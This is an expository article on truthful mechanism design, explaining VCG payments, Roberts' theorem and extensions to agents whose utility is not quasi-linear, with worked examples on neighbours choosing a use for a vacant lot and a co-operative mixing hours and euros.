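# Truthful mechanisms when agents' values are not measured in money: VCG-style payments without quasi-linear utility

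## VCG payments and the assumption that value is an amount of money

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making collective decisions when each person's preferences are private. For example, a town may have to choose which bridge to build, or a seller may have to decide which bidder gets a painting. Whoever runs the procedure must ask people what they want, and they may lie. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is the best-known way to get honest answers. The organiser picks the outcome with the largest total reported value, then charges each person for the loss her presence causes the others, so nobody gains by lying.

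VCG is named after three economists. In 1961, William Vickrey studied a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, devised charges for goods that a group shares. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a conglomerate's subunits to send accurate information to its head.

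The proof that VCG works assumes that a person's benefit from an outcome is an amount of money, so that we can subtract her payment from it. Many benefits are not amounts of money. How much of VCG still holds without the assumption depends on which part of the assumption fails, so this section first explains what the assumption does.

An *outcome* is what the group decides, such as a project, an assignment of objects or a budget, excluding any payments used to keep reports honest. An agent's *type* is her private preferences over pairs of outcome and payment, including, for instance, whether she would rather have the bridge and pay 40 dollars or have no bridge and pay nothing. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns everyone's reports into one outcome and a payment for each agent. It is *truthful* if honest reporting is a best choice for every agent whatever the others report. This is a strong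 requirement, since it must hold even when the others lie, but it means that an agent need not guess what they will do. A truthful mechanism is also called "strategy-proof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".

Mechanisms use payments because very little is possible without them. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may hold any ranking of the options, a voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and can select any of three or more options is truthful only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Majority rule is truthful with two options, but it ignores how much voters care. Asking them how much they care does not help by itself. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, consider a rule that carries out a project whenever the reported valuations add up to more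 than zero, with no money changing hands. A supporter who expects the project to be rejected can report a higher valuation for free, and payments discourage this by making the higher report cost money.

### One decision in numbers

Three neighbours, Ruth, Omar and Ines, share a vacant lot and must choose between a playground, a garden and a car park. Each reports, for every option, the most she or he would pay to have it rather than leave the lot empty. Suppose that all three are honest and that the reports, in dollars, are these:

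| | Playground | Garden | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Ines | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 |

The playground has the largest total value, so the neighbours build it. The usual way to set the charges is the *Clarke rule*, under which each agent pays the difference between the total value the others could have had without her and the total value they get with her.

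We find Ruth's payment by removing her row. Omar and Ines together value the playground, garden and car park at 30, 60 and 70 dollars, so without Ruth the car park would win and they would get 70. With the playground they get 30, so Ruth pays the difference of 40. Without Omar, the totals are 90, 30 and 40. The playground still wins, so he pays nothing. Without Ines, the totals are 60, 70 and 30, so the garden would win. Her presence lowers what the other two get from 70 to 60, so she pays 10. After payments, Ruth and Ines are each 20 dollars ahead. Omar, who values the playground at zero, ends up where he started.

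Omar wanted the garden and could have got it by overstating its value. If he writes 65 for it instead of 50, its total rises to 95 and it wins. But Ruth and Ines could have had 90 without him and now get 30, so he is charged 60 for a garden worth 50 to him. Ruth might instead understate the playground's value to lower her bill. As long as she writes more than 50, the playground still wins and her bill stays at 40, because the bill depends only on the other two rows. If she writes less than 50, the garden wins, and she pays 10 for something worth 20 to her, which leaves her 10 ahead instead of 20.

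The organiser cannot simply share the 50 dollars collected among the neighbours, because that could give them a reason to misreport their values. Osborne and Rubinstein show this with two people who split the payments equally. One values a project at 1 and the other reports 10. If the first reports −8 instead of 1, the project still goes ahead, but the second person's report now changes the outcome, so the second must pay 8. The first receives half of that and finishes with 5 instead of 1.

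### Why honesty is a best choice

Write $v_i(a)$ for the value that agent $i$ reports for outcome $a$. The organiser chooses an outcome $a^*$ that maximizes $\sum_j v_j(a)$, the total over all agents, and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = h_i - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*),$$

where $h_i$ may be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. The Clarke rule is one choice of it: $h_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b)$, the best that the others could do by themselves. Clarke's original charges had the same feature, a fixed part that a person cannot alter by changing her own reported demand.

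Now suppose that agent $i$ reports honestly. Her utility is her value for the outcome minus her payment, and substituting the formula for the payment gives

$$v_i(a^*) - p_i = v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*) - h_i.$$

The first two terms on the right add up to the total value of $a^*$, computed with her true values and the others' reports. She cannot affect the last term, so she does best when this total is as large as possible. If she tells the truth, the organiser maximizes this total. A lie can change her utility only by changing the outcome to one whose total is no larger. The argument holds whether or not the others are honest, because it takes their reports as given.

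The Clarke rule adds two properties when no agent's value for any outcome is below zero. It never produces a negative charge, because the others' best total is at least what they get from $a^*$; economists call this *no subsidy*. It is also *individually rational*, meaning that no honest agent ends up below her fallback (here, the empty lot at no payment). Her final utility is the total value of $a^*$ minus the most the others could have had without her. That maximum cannot exceed the total value, including her own value, of the outcome they would have chosen, and no outcome has a higher total than $a^*$.

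Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves that when the set of possible values is connected, meaning it has no gaps, any two payment rules that make the same rule for choosing outcomes truthful differ only in the term $h_i$. In that case, a truthful mechanism that maximizes total value must use VCG payments.

### What quasi-linear utility assumes

The proof depends on the displayed equation for the honest agent's utility. The left side writes her utility as $v_i(a) - p_i$, a value minus a payment in the same unit, which assumes that utility is *quasi-linear*. Her own value can be added to the others' values to give the total only because of this assumption. Clarke acknowledged the limitation in 1971, when he wrote that his assumptions "set aside income effects".

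The short formula contains three assumptions. The most obvious is that payment enters additively, so that each dollar paid lowers utility by one unit, whatever the outcome and however much has already been paid. This fails for a buyer who must borrow. Suppose Ruth has 10 dollars and must repay 2 dollars for every dollar she borrows. Her charge of 40 dollars then costs her 70, and the playground is worth only 60 to her, so reporting truthfully gives her a net loss of 10 dollars. VCG is no longer truthful for her, because if she had reported 45 for the playground, the garden would have won at a charge of 10 dollars, which she could pay without borrowing, and she would have had a net gain of 10 dollars.

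Quasi-linear utility also rules out *income effects*, where the amount an agent has already paid or received changes what she is willing to pay. A budget cap is an everyday example. If Ruth has 25 dollars and cannot borrow, she would pay all 25 to get the playground instead of a free garden. If the garden costs 10 dollars, she can pay only 15 more for the playground, though her liking for either has not changed. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, list budget constraints, lack of liquidity and wealth effects among the common violations of quasi-linearity, along with schemes that allocate by points instead of cash.

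These two assumptions are closer than they look. Ruth the borrower also has income effects. She would rather have the playground at 22 dollars than the garden for nothing, but if both prices rise by 10 dollars, she would rather have the garden. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (Nehama, 2019) uses such reversals as a test. Some quasi-linear formula describes an agent's preferences exactly when adding the same amount to both payments never reverses her ranking of two outcome-payment pairs, given two technical conditions (her preferences are continuous in money, and some payment or compensation can make any outcome worse or better than a fixed reference pair). A utility function that doesn't look quasi-linear, such as the exponential of value minus payment, can therefore describe a person who chooses exactly as a quasi-linear agent does. Income effects cause the problem because they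 change what people choose, whereas additivity depends only on how the economist writes the function.

Instead of a value, the mechanism could ask Ruth for the largest charge she would accept for each option. This would work if her preferences were what Ma and colleagues call *parallel*, meaning that, within the relevant range, the extra amount she would pay for one outcome over another does not depend on the price of the other. Her reversal at a price gap of 22 shows that they are not parallel.

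The remaining assumption is that one unit can measure every agent's value. This requires, in part, that each agent can state her benefit in the unit in which she pays. Nisan calls money "a yardstick" for how much people prefer one thing to another, and adds that the existence of this yardstick is an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) studies a case where it is much less reasonable, in which residents vote on how to divide public money among services such as schools, parks and transport. A parent may be sure that she wants more spent on schools but have no dollar figure for the benefit. If the benefit is not financial, or nobody can quantify it, Wagner and Meir call value minus payment "a meaningless expression".

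Adding up reports across people treats a dollar as the same amount of benefit whoever holds it. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine two rich people who gain slightly from a project and value it at 100 each, and ninety-nine poor people whom it hurts badly but who could pay only 1 each to stop it. The total is 101 in favour, so the project goes ahead, and the rich pay nothing because it would have gone ahead without either one of them. Everyone has reported honestly, so the fault seems to lie in using the total as a measure of welfare. Truthfulness does not require a dollar to be worth the same to everyone, because the proof only subtracts an agent's payment from her own benefit.

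### The price-list test

There is another way to describe truthful mechanisms that makes it easier to see what goes wrong without quasi-linear utility. Hold the reports of Omar and Ines fixed and ask what Ruth can bring about by varying hers. She can get the playground for 40, the garden for 10 or the car park for nothing, and no report gets her any of them more cheaply. In effect she is choosing from a price list that the other two have written. All three neighbours face such a list:

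| Price in dollars | Playground | Garden | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Ruth | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| For Omar | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| For Ines | 10 | 0 | 40 |

A mechanism is truthful if and only if it has this structure. With the others' reports fixed, the agent faces a list of outcomes at prices she cannot change, and an honest report gets her the outcome she likes best at those prices. Nisan's proof is short. If two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, an agent whose honest report led to the higher price would send the other report instead. If honesty got her anything less than her favourite outcome at the listed prices, she would send a report that got her the favourite. Conversely, an agent who already gets her favourite at prices she cannot change gains nothing by lying. Economists call this result the taxation principle; *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024)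 traces the idea to Peter Hammond in 1979 and the name to Roger Guesnerie in 1981.

That argument holds whenever agents prefer to pay less, even if their utility is not a value minus a payment. Ma and colleagues point out that the test also works for any utility that falls strictly as the payment rises. The price list therefore still works without quasi-linear utility.

The difficulty is that three neighbours choosing from three separate price lists must all choose the same option, because there is only one lot. VCG prices make each agent's gain from an option, her value minus her price, equal to the group total minus a constant of her own, so everyone ranks the options alike. Ruth's gains are 20, 10 and 0, which are the group totals of 90, 80 and 70 minus 70. Omar's are 0, −10 and −20, the same totals minus 90. Clarke observed this agreement in his own scheme, where participants who each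 choose a level of the public good separately all choose the same one. The agreement fails when Ruth is a borrower. If she reports 60 for the playground, all three price lists stay the same, but at those prices she now wants the garden, while Omar and Ines still choose the playground.

### Roberts' theorem

VCG prices are one way to make separate choices coincide, and it is natural to ask for others. For quasi-linear agents Kevin Roberts answered the question in 1979. Suppose that there are at least three outcomes, that the mechanism can select each of them, and that an agent's values may be any numbers whatever. Then every truthful mechanism without chance chooses an outcome that maximizes

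$$c_a + \sum_i w_i v_i(a),$$

where $w_i$ is a non-negative weight for agent $i$ and $c_a$ is a fixed bonus (or handicap) for outcome $a$, both set before anyone reports. Such rules go by the name of *affine maximizers*. Roberts' own proof is hard going. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call it somewhat "magical" and offer a replacement that they hope others can extend.

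The VCG payments change to match. In the formula, the others' values are now multiplied by their weights, the bonus is added, and the sum is divided by the agent's own weight. If Omar has a weight of 2 and the other two have a weight of 1, the totals become 90, 130 and 100, and the garden wins. Omar's presence reduces Ruth and Ines's combined value by 60. He pays half of that, 30, which leaves him a gain of 20. With equal weights, a bonus of 15 for the garden would also have changed the decision, by raising its total from 80 to 95. Putting all the weight on one person gives a dictatorship, which also belongs to this family. If the organiser may not charge anyone, only dictatorships remain in the family, as in the result of Gibbard and Satterthwaite.

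With two outcomes there are many more truthful rules, including majority voting. The condition that values be unrestricted matters just as much. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives an example with two agents and three outcomes a, b and c, where every value lies between 0 and 1. The rule normally compares the summed values, with a handicap of 1.5 on a. But if the first agent prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and the second prefers b to c by at least 0.5, c wins outright, even if b has the larger sum. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, but no choice of weights and bonuses reproduces it. Auctions restrict values in a different way. A bidder who loses a painting usually does not care which other bidder gets it, so her values for those outcomes are all equal, and Roberts' theorem does not apply.

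## Why truthful reporting does not need a common unit

The VCG proof subtracts Ruth's charge only from her own benefit, so Ruth could seemingly pay in dollars and Omar in something else, such as hours of work, and both would still have reason to be honest. Nehama argues that this is correct, and that many accounts of VCG misidentify what makes it truthful.

He starts from the fact that a utility function only summarises an agent's choices, so any other function that ranks the pairs of outcome and payment in the same order represents those choices equally well. If two such functions are both quasi-linear, they differ only by a constant. For instance, adding 100 to Ruth's value for every option changes none of her choices.

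Adding 100 to each of Ruth's values also leaves the mechanism's choice and charges unchanged. All three totals rise by 100, so the playground still wins. Ruth's charge does not include her own values, and under the Clarke rule Omar's and Ines's charges are each the difference between two totals that both include the extra 100, so it cancels. The organiser therefore needs to know only Ruth's preferences and may use any quasi-linear function that fits them. Those preferences concern what she herself gets and pays. They don't show whether a dollar means more to her than to Omar, so her reason to be honest cannot depend on that.

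On Nehama's account, truthful reporting requires that the organiser be able to fine each agent on a continuous scale, because a VCG charge can be any amount. The fine must also enter the agent's utility as a separate term, subtracted in the same way whatever the outcome. The scale can differ between agents, and the simplest case is fining them in different currencies.

Nehama disputes the common view that VCG works because people can pass money to one another. He quotes Nisan, who introduces money as something players can transfer and adds that it will "allow us to do things that we could not do otherwise". The criticism fits Nisan's wording, but Nisan's proof does not use transfers either, since nobody has to receive what Ruth pays. In some real schemes, nobody receives the payments. *Optimal Mechanisms for Consumer Surplus Maximization* (Ezra, Schoepflin and Shaulker, 2024) gives the example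 of welfare offices that ration benefits through long application forms or queues, which take applicants' time and effort. It also gives the example of Bitcoin, where computers compete for the right to add the next block of transactions by solving a hard puzzle whose solution has no other value. Such payments can keep people honest, but they are pure waste. If two people value a benefit almost equally and the winner must queue for as long as the loser would have been willing to, the queue uses up nearly everything the winner gains.

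### Weights as conversion rates

The weights in Roberts' theorem make it possible to run one mechanism on several units. State each agent's value $v_i(a)$ in the unit in which she pays. The organiser chooses the outcome $a^*$ with the highest weighted total, including its bonus $c_{a^*}$, and an agent with a positive weight $w_i$ pays

$$p_i = h_i - \frac{1}{w_i}\Big(c_{a^*} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j v_j(a^*)\Big).$$

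Omar's weight of 2 in the neighbours' vote gave him extra influence, but a weight can also be a conversion rate. Multiplying by $w_i$ turns agent $i$'s hours or euros into points, which the organiser can add up. Everything inside the large brackets is in points, and the factor $1/w_i$ converts it back into agent $i$'s own unit. Nisan's one-step proof of truthfulness multiplies agent $i$'s utility by $w_i$, which gives the weighted total minus $w_i h_i$. She cannot affect $w_i h_i$, and an honest report makes the weighted total as large as possible.

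Suppose two members of a housing co-operative must choose between option A and option B. Mara is short of cash and pays in hours of work for the co-operative. Option A is worth 3 hours to her, meaning she would work up to 3 hours to get it, and B is worth nothing. Piet pays in euros, and B is worth 40 euros to him and A nothing. The co-operative has fixed a rate of 20 euros an hour, so A wins with a score of 60 to B's 40. Without Mara, B would have won and Piet would have gained 40 euros' worth of benefit. At the fixed rate that is 2 hours, so Mara works 2 hours for an option worth 3 to her, and Piet pays nothing.

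Neither can do better by lying. If Mara reports less than 2 hours, B wins and she loses her gain of 1 hour. If Piet reports 70 euros, B wins, but he has to pay 60 euros for something worth 40 to him. The same reasoning works at any other fixed rate:

| Euros per hour | Score of A | Score of B | Winner | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 | B | Piet pays 30 euros |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | A | Mara works 2 hours |
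| 40 | 120 | 40 | A | Mara works 1 hour |

Now let Mara name the rate herself, on the grounds that she knows best what her time is worth. She says 1,000 euros an hour. A scores 3,000, B still scores 40, and her charge falls to 40/1,000 of an hour, or 0.04 hours, which is less than two and a half minutes. Her report of 3 hours was honest, and she has cheated only on the rate. The mechanism now fails the price-list test, because with Piet's report held fixed, Mara can get A for 2 hours or for 0.04 hours depending on what she writes. Hence a rule for any mechanism of this kind: *an agent's conversion rate must not depend on her own report.*

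Letting Piet choose the rate would not help. With two people, the rate for one is also the rate for the other, so Piet would name one cent an hour and get B for three cents. A third member with a stake in the decision could choose a rate that favours the option she prefers. The safe course is to fix the rate before anyone reports, as the weights in Roberts' theorem are fixed, or to have it set by someone who does not care which option wins.

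The rule does not require the co-operative to know how much an hour of work bothers Mara. Suppose A gives her 12 units of satisfaction and each hour of work takes away 4. Dividing both numbers by 4 leaves her choices unchanged and shows that A is worth 3 hours of work to her, so she would report 3. If each hour took away 6 units, A would be worth 2 hours and she would report 2. The hours she reports therefore already reflect how much she minds the work. A problem arises if the co-operative also asks her about this separately and uses the answer to set her charge.

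Someone may object that a sum of hours and euros, weighted at a rate the organiser has picked, does not measure anything. The table makes this objection hard to dismiss, because B wins at 10 euros an hour and A wins at 20. Mara and Piet report honestly at both rates, so their incentives give no reason to prefer either one. The objection puts in doubt whether A deserves to win, but not whether the reports are honest. Nehama acknowledges a related drawback. With a common currency, if a mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total and its payments sum to zero, the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no one can be made better off without hurting someone else. Hours and euros do not add up to a sum that could be zero, so a balanced budget is harder even to define, and balance no longer guarantees Pareto-optimality.

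### Charges that hurt unevenly

So far each further hour or euro has hurt as much as the one before. Suppose instead that agent $i$'s utility is $v_i(a) - f_i(z)$, where $z$ is what she pays and $f_i$ is an increasing function that the organiser knows. The organiser first computes the ordinary VCG payment $p_i$ and then charges the sum that hurts her by exactly that much:

$$z_i = f_i^{-1}(p_i).$$

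Her utility is then $v_i(a) - p_i$, as in the original proof, and honesty is again a best choice.

This repairs the mechanism for Ruth the borrower, who has 10 dollars and repays double whatever she borrows. A charge of $z$ dollars costs her $z$ up to 10 and $2z - 10$ beyond that. For the playground, the organiser therefore charges her 25 dollars instead of the VCG payment of 40. She borrows 15 and repays 30, so the charge costs her 40 in total. The playground now leaves her 20 better off, as it did when she had enough cash. The garden's price stays at 10 because she can pay it without borrowing. All three neighbours again choose the playground from their price lists, and the organiser collects 15 dollars less than before.

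In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) need the same kind of knowledge for computer networks that use slower service in place of payments. They assume a publicly known mapping from worse service to lost value. The mapping may differ from user to user but must cover every loss from zero upwards. This range matters in practice because if the longest delay a server can impose reduces a user's benefit by only 5 dollars' worth, no delay can replace a payment of 40 dollars.

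If $f_i$ is private, the method breaks down. Suppose Ruth has plenty of savings and the organiser asks whether she would have to borrow. Saying yes cuts her charge from 40 dollars to 25 for the same playground, so she says yes. If the organiser stops asking and charges everyone 40, someone who really would have to borrow is again better off understating the playground's value. An unknown slope in $f_i$ does no harm, since Mara could remove it by stating her benefit in hours, but an unknown bend does, since no change of unit can make Ruth's cost of paying linear.

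Nehama allows for such functions in an extension of his result, and he concedes that knowing them may seem a very strong assumption. He argues that the standard model makes it too, since it assumes that a payment of $z$ lowers utility by $z$. This is logically right, but it is harder to know when each person runs out of cash than to assume that modest payments hurt in proportion to their size. Wagner and Meir use the same kind of rescaling in their budget mechanism, with one function $f$ for all voters, but they also divide each voter's charge by a coefficient taken from that voter's own ballot, which may violate the conversion-rate rule.

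A utility can also be equivalent to a subtraction without being written as one. *Truthful Mechanisms for Generalized Utilitarian Problems* (Melideo, Penna and colleagues, 2004) considers a network whose links sometimes fail. Each link has its own owner, who alone knows how reliable it is, and the organiser wants to send a message by the most reliable route. Suppose one route has two links that work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, so a message gets through with probability 0.72, and the only other route works with probability 0.6. The owner of an unused link receives 1 euro. The owner of a link in use is paid only if it works, and the amount in euros is the reliability of the rest of her route divided by that of the best route without her. For the first link this is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33 euros, so its owner's expected payment is 0.9 times that, or 1.20 euros.

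If her link worked with probability 0.7, her route would have a reliability of 0.56 and would lose to the other route. If she reported this honestly, she would receive 1 euro. If she claimed 0.9, her link would be used, but her expected payment would be only 0.7 times 1.33 euros, or about 0.93 euros. The owner multiplies her reliability by her payment, and the organiser multiplies the reliabilities of the links. Taking logarithms turns both products into sums, and the payment rule into a VCG payment.

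Melideo and colleagues prove a more general result. Any operation can replace addition if the order and grouping of its inputs do not matter and its result never falls when an input rises. The same operation must combine an agent's value with her payment and combine the agents' values into the group's objective, and the set of possible outcomes must not depend on private information. In one of their examples, which uses the minimum as the operation, an organiser rents machines and wants the last job to finish as early as possible. Each owner receives a fixed sum minus her machine's working time or a cap set by the mechanism, whichever is smaller. A truthful mechanism then finds the best schedule, whereas Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen had proved that no truthful mechanism always does so with quasi-linear utility. Under the new mechanism, however, an owner can end up with a loss if her machine's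 working time exceeds the fixed sum.

This result still uses a single scale for all agents and drops only the addition. Nehama instead keeps the subtraction inside each agent's utility and gives up the common scale.

### Preferences that are quasi-linear only above a threshold

Nehama also asks how much of an agent's preferences must be quasi-linear. A buyer who can walk away will never pay more for a painting than it is worth to her, so it should not matter how she ranks two ways of overpaying. He calls a quasi-linear function $u$ a *positive representation* of an agent's preferences if it correctly ranks any two outcome-payment pairs when at least one has a utility of zero or more. When both utilities are below zero, $u$ may rank the pairs wrongly.

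His example has three outcomes, a, b and c, and an agent with the following utility from each at a payment of $z$:

| Outcome | Utility at low payments | Utility at higher payments |
|---|---|---|
| a | $1 - z$ | $1 - z$ |
| b | $2 - z$, up to a payment of 2 | $4 - 2z$ |
| c | $3 - z$, up to a payment of 3 | $9 - 3z$ |

As long as she pays no more than an outcome is worth to her, she behaves like a quasi-linear agent with values of 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c. Beyond that point, each further unit of payment lowers her utility by 1 with a, 2 with b and 3 with c. At a payment of 6 for any of them, her utilities are −5, −8 and −9, so she likes a best and c least, the opposite of her ranking when all three are free. The functions $1-z$, $2-z$ and $3-z$ are a positive representation of these preferences. Raising all three by 6 would not give another positive representation, because at a payment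 of 6 the new functions would be positive and would still rank c highest. Lowering all three by the same amount would give one.

The mechanism for such agents is the weighted VCG mechanism from above, run on any positive representation of their preferences. By Nehama's first theorem, it is truthful if the term $h_i$ is never large enough to make an honest agent's represented utility negative. The ordinary VCG argument shows that honesty gives her the highest represented utility she can get, and the limit on $h_i$ ensures that this is at least zero. The representation therefore reliably compares the honest result with anything she could bring about by lying, even a price far above what the outcome is worth to her. The Clarke rule satisfies this limit if no represented value is negative.

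A flat entry fee shows why the limit is needed. Suppose nobody else cares which outcome wins. The mechanism picks $c$, and under the Clarke rule the agent pays nothing. Now add a fee of 6 that the agent must pay whatever the outcome. A quasi-linear agent would still tell the truth, since the fee is the same for every report. But the agent in the example gets $c$ at a payment of 6, for a utility of −9, and could have had −5 by pretending to want $a$. In standard VCG, the choice of $h_i$ affects only how much money each party ends up with, but when preferences are quasi-linear only above a threshold, it also affects whether agents have an incentive to report truthfully.

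The second theorem extends Roberts' result to these preferences. It assumes that there are at least three outcomes, that the mechanism can select all of them, and that it never charges an agent more than her represented value for the chosen outcome. It also assumes that each agent's positive representation can be any quasi-linear function whose lowest value is zero, with exactly one type for each such function. Then every truthful deterministic mechanism is a weighted VCG mechanism, with weights and bonuses fixed in advance. Nehama proves this by reducing it to Roberts' theorem. Given such a mechanism, he builds another for ordinary quasi-linear agents. The new mechanism subtracts each agent's lowest value from all her values, finds the type that matches the result and passes that type to the original mechanism. It is also truthful and can select every outcome, so Roberts' theorem determines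 its form, and the original mechanism has the same form.

Nehama argues, partly from the brevity of the proof, that these agents are really quasi-linear even though they don't appear to be. He describes them as essentially the only agents with unrestricted values for the outcomes for whom economists have so far found a nontrivial truthful mechanism, though his theorems do not rule out others. Parallel preferences are close to his class, but they have to be quasi-linear only where the payment and the utility are both at least zero.

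## When willingness to pay can stand in for value

A parent with no dollar value for a playground can still name the price above which she would rather go without it. *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2016) identified preferences for which VCG works when that price replaces the value. Two years later, Ma and colleagues added weights and an extension of Roberts' theorem. *Domain expansion of the pivotal mechanism* (Hashimoto and Saitoh, 2010) had already extended Clarke's mechanism for public goods to a wider set of preferences than quasi-linear ones.

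Write $u_i(a,z)$ for agent $i$'s utility from outcome $a$ at payment $z$. Ma and colleagues assume that it falls continuously and strictly as the payment rises, and that a large enough payment makes any outcome worse than the agent's least preferred outcome for free. That free outcome is her fallback. Her *willingness to pay* for $a$, written $m_i(a)$, is the payment that makes $a$ exactly as good as the fallback:

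$$u_i(a, m_i(a)) = \min_b u_i(b,0).$$

It is never negative, and for the least preferred outcome it is zero.

In the vote on the vacant lot, the neighbours measured their values against an empty lot, which was not on the ballot. Ines reported 30 dollars for the playground, 10 for the garden and 40 for the car park. If she measured them against a free garden, her least preferred option, her values would be 20, 0 and 30. Because she is quasi-linear, changing the fallback subtracts 10 dollars from each value and changes nothing else.

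The choice of fallback matters more for Ruth, who has 10 dollars in cash and repays 2 dollars for each one she borrows. If the fallback is a free car park, she would pay up to 35 dollars for the playground or 15 for the garden, a difference of 20. But she would pay up to 25 for the playground if the fallback is a free garden, and the organiser cannot work out that amount from the first two alone.

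### Parallel preferences

Willingness to pay is enough when that discrepancy cannot arise. A type is *parallel* if, for any two outcomes $a$ and $b$ such that the agent likes $a$ at least as much as $b$ when both are free,

$$u_i\big(a,\; z + m_i(a) - m_i(b)\big) = u_i(b,z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } m_i(b).$$

Suppose agent $i$ pays $z$ for outcome $b$. Replacing $b$ with $a$ and adding the fixed amount $m_i(a) - m_i(b)$ to her payment leaves her as well off as before, whatever $z$ was. On a graph of her utility against her payment, the curves for different outcomes need not be straight, but they are sideways shifts of one another, at least where payments are not negative and she is no worse off than at her fallback.

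Suppose Ruth now has a parallel type whose utility is not linear in the payment. The table below gives her utilities, which change linearly between the listed payments. Dashes mark the cells where her utility would be below her fallback utility of zero.

| Payment in dollars | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Garden | 40 | 20 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
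| Car park | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Her willingness to pay is $60 for the playground, $20 for the garden and $0 for the car park. To check the condition, we move the garden row $40 to the right, and its entries of 40, 20 and 0 then match the end of the playground row. The car park has only one entry to check, and it matches the playground's entry at $60 and the garden's at $20.

Paying the first 10 dollars lowers Ruth's utility by 10 units if she gets the playground and by 20 if she gets the garden, so her utility is not a value minus a payment. But going from 40 to 50 dollars for the playground also lowers her utility by 20 units, and her utility at 40 dollars is 40, the same as with a free garden. Ma and colleagues explain that the utility a parallel agent loses by paying one more dollar depends on her current level of utility, not on the size of her bill. For Ruth the borrower, the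 loss depends on the bill instead, and the utility she loses per dollar doubles when her bill reaches 10 dollars, however happy she is with what she gets.

Now suppose that her utility falls at a different rate for each of the two better outcomes:

| Payment in dollars | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Garden | 50 | 25 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
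| Car park | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Every row is a straight line, and her willingness to pay is again 60, 20 and 0, but the type is not parallel. She would pay 10 dollars more for the playground than for the garden if the garden were free, 25 more if the garden cost 10 dollars, and 40 more if it cost 20. Such preferences could come from the timing of the bill, one of the examples in Ma and colleagues' first paper. If the neighbours can plant the garden next week but the playground will take two years, a dollar due now for the garden may matter more to her than a dollar due later for the playground.

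The two tables give the same three numbers for willingness to pay, so a mechanism that uses only those numbers treats the two Ruths alike. It can be truthful for both only if they want the same thing under every price list it offers.

### The generalized weighted VCG mechanism

Ma and colleagues keep the rule of the weighted VCG mechanism and put willingness to pay where the values were. The organiser fixes a non-negative weight $w_i$ for each agent and a bonus or handicap $c_a$ for each outcome. She collects the agents' types, works out every $m_i(a)$, and chooses an outcome $a^*$ that maximizes

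$$c_a + \sum_i w_i m_i(a).$$

She breaks ties in a way that does not depend on the reports. To find agent $i$'s payment, write $S_i(a) = c_a + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j m_j(a)$ for the score of $a$ without her. If her weight is positive, she pays

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big(\max_b S_i(b) - S_i(a^*)\Big).$$

An agent with zero weight pays nothing. The organiser needs only one number per outcome from each agent, so agents can submit bids without revealing the rest of their preferences.

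In this example, Ruth is the same as in the first table. Omar is willing to pay 0 dollars for the playground, 50 for the garden and 30 for the car park, and Ines is willing to pay 20, 0 and 30. If all three have a weight of 1 and there are no bonuses, the totals are 80 for the playground, 70 for the garden and 60 for the car park. Ruth pays 40 dollars, Ines pays 10 and Omar pays nothing, as in the original vote.

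Ruth should bid honestly if doing so gets her the option she most prefers at the prices she faces. The other two rows set those prices at 40 dollars for the playground, 10 for the garden and nothing for the car park. After payment, the three options give her utilities of 40, 20 and 0, so she wants the playground, which the mechanism picks. In the second table, Ruth faces the same prices, but her utility after payment is 20 for the playground and 25 for the garden. She now wants the garden and can get it by bidding 45 for the playground instead of 60.

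The general proof uses the price-list test, so it has to show that each agent faces prices she cannot change and that all agents' favourites at those prices coincide. For an agent with a positive weight, the listed price of outcome $a$ is

$$p_i(a) = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big(\max_b S_i(b) - S_i(a)\Big).$$

An agent's price list does not depend on her own report. No price is negative, and the outcome that would score best without her is free. Ma and colleagues call price lists with these last two features *standard*.

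Because something on the list is free, an agent who gets her favourite ends up no worse off than at her fallback. She therefore never wants an outcome priced above her willingness to pay. Take two outcomes $a$ and $b$ that she can have at or below her willingness to pay, and suppose she likes $a$ at least as much when both are free. If $a$ leaves the larger gap between willingness to pay and price, then $p_i(a) \le p_i(b) + m_i(a) - m_i(b)$. Utility falls as payment rises, so

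$$u_i(a, p_i(a)) \;\ge\; u_i\big(a,\; p_i(b) + m_i(a) - m_i(b)\big) = u_i(b, p_i(b)).$$

The equality is the parallel condition. The same steps with the inequality reversed cover the case where $b$ leaves the larger gap. Her favourite is thus whichever outcome maximizes $m_i(a) - p_i(a)$, and substituting the formula for the price gives

$$w_i\big(m_i(a) - p_i(a)\big) = c_a + \sum_j w_j m_j(a) - \max_b S_i(b).$$

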